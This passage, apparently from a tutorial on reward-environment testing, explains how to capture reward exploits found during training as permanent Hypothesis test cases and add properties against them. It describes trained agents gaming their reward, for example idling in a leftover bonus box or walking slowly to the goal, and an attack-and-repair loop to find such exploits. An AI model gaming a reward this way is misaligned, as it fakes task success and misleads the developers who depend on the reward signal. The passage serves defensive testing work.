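The rows about answers and attacking models may not apply to a control task, and a verifier for math answers has no loops to test. For coding tasks, the 16-answer audit can also show which tasks to repair first. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives.

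When a test or a training run reveals an exploit, the tester should first save the exact input. Hypothesis keeps failing cases automatically, but its default settings for shared test servers turn this storage off. Writing the case into the test makes it permanent. If the forgotten box is centered at (−4, 7), for example, the test becomes:

```python
from hypothesis import assume, example, given

@example((-4.0, 7.0), (0.0, 0.0)).via("exploit from a training run")
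@given(position, action)
def test_step(s, a):
    assume(distance(s) > 0.5)
    check_step(s, a)
```

Every time the test runs, Hypothesis now tries the agent standing still in the box before any random case. This case catches the same bug if it returns, but it could miss a bonus in a different place. The tester therefore also needs a general property that the exploit violates. `check_step` already has one, because it allows a bonus only at the goal.

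Some exploits, such as the slow walk to the goal that the room's intended formula favors, violate none of the existing properties. A tester who sees this walk in training can add the property that inserting a pause into a successful walk must lower the return.

Subtracting 0.1 per step would make the formula satisfy this rule, but it would also change the correct return for an idle episode from 0 to −100. The tester has to update the old do-nothing test, then confirm that the new rule accepts known good behavior and rejects the exploit. The search for exploits then restarts on the repaired program. Zhong and colleagues stop when the attacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds of attack and repair.
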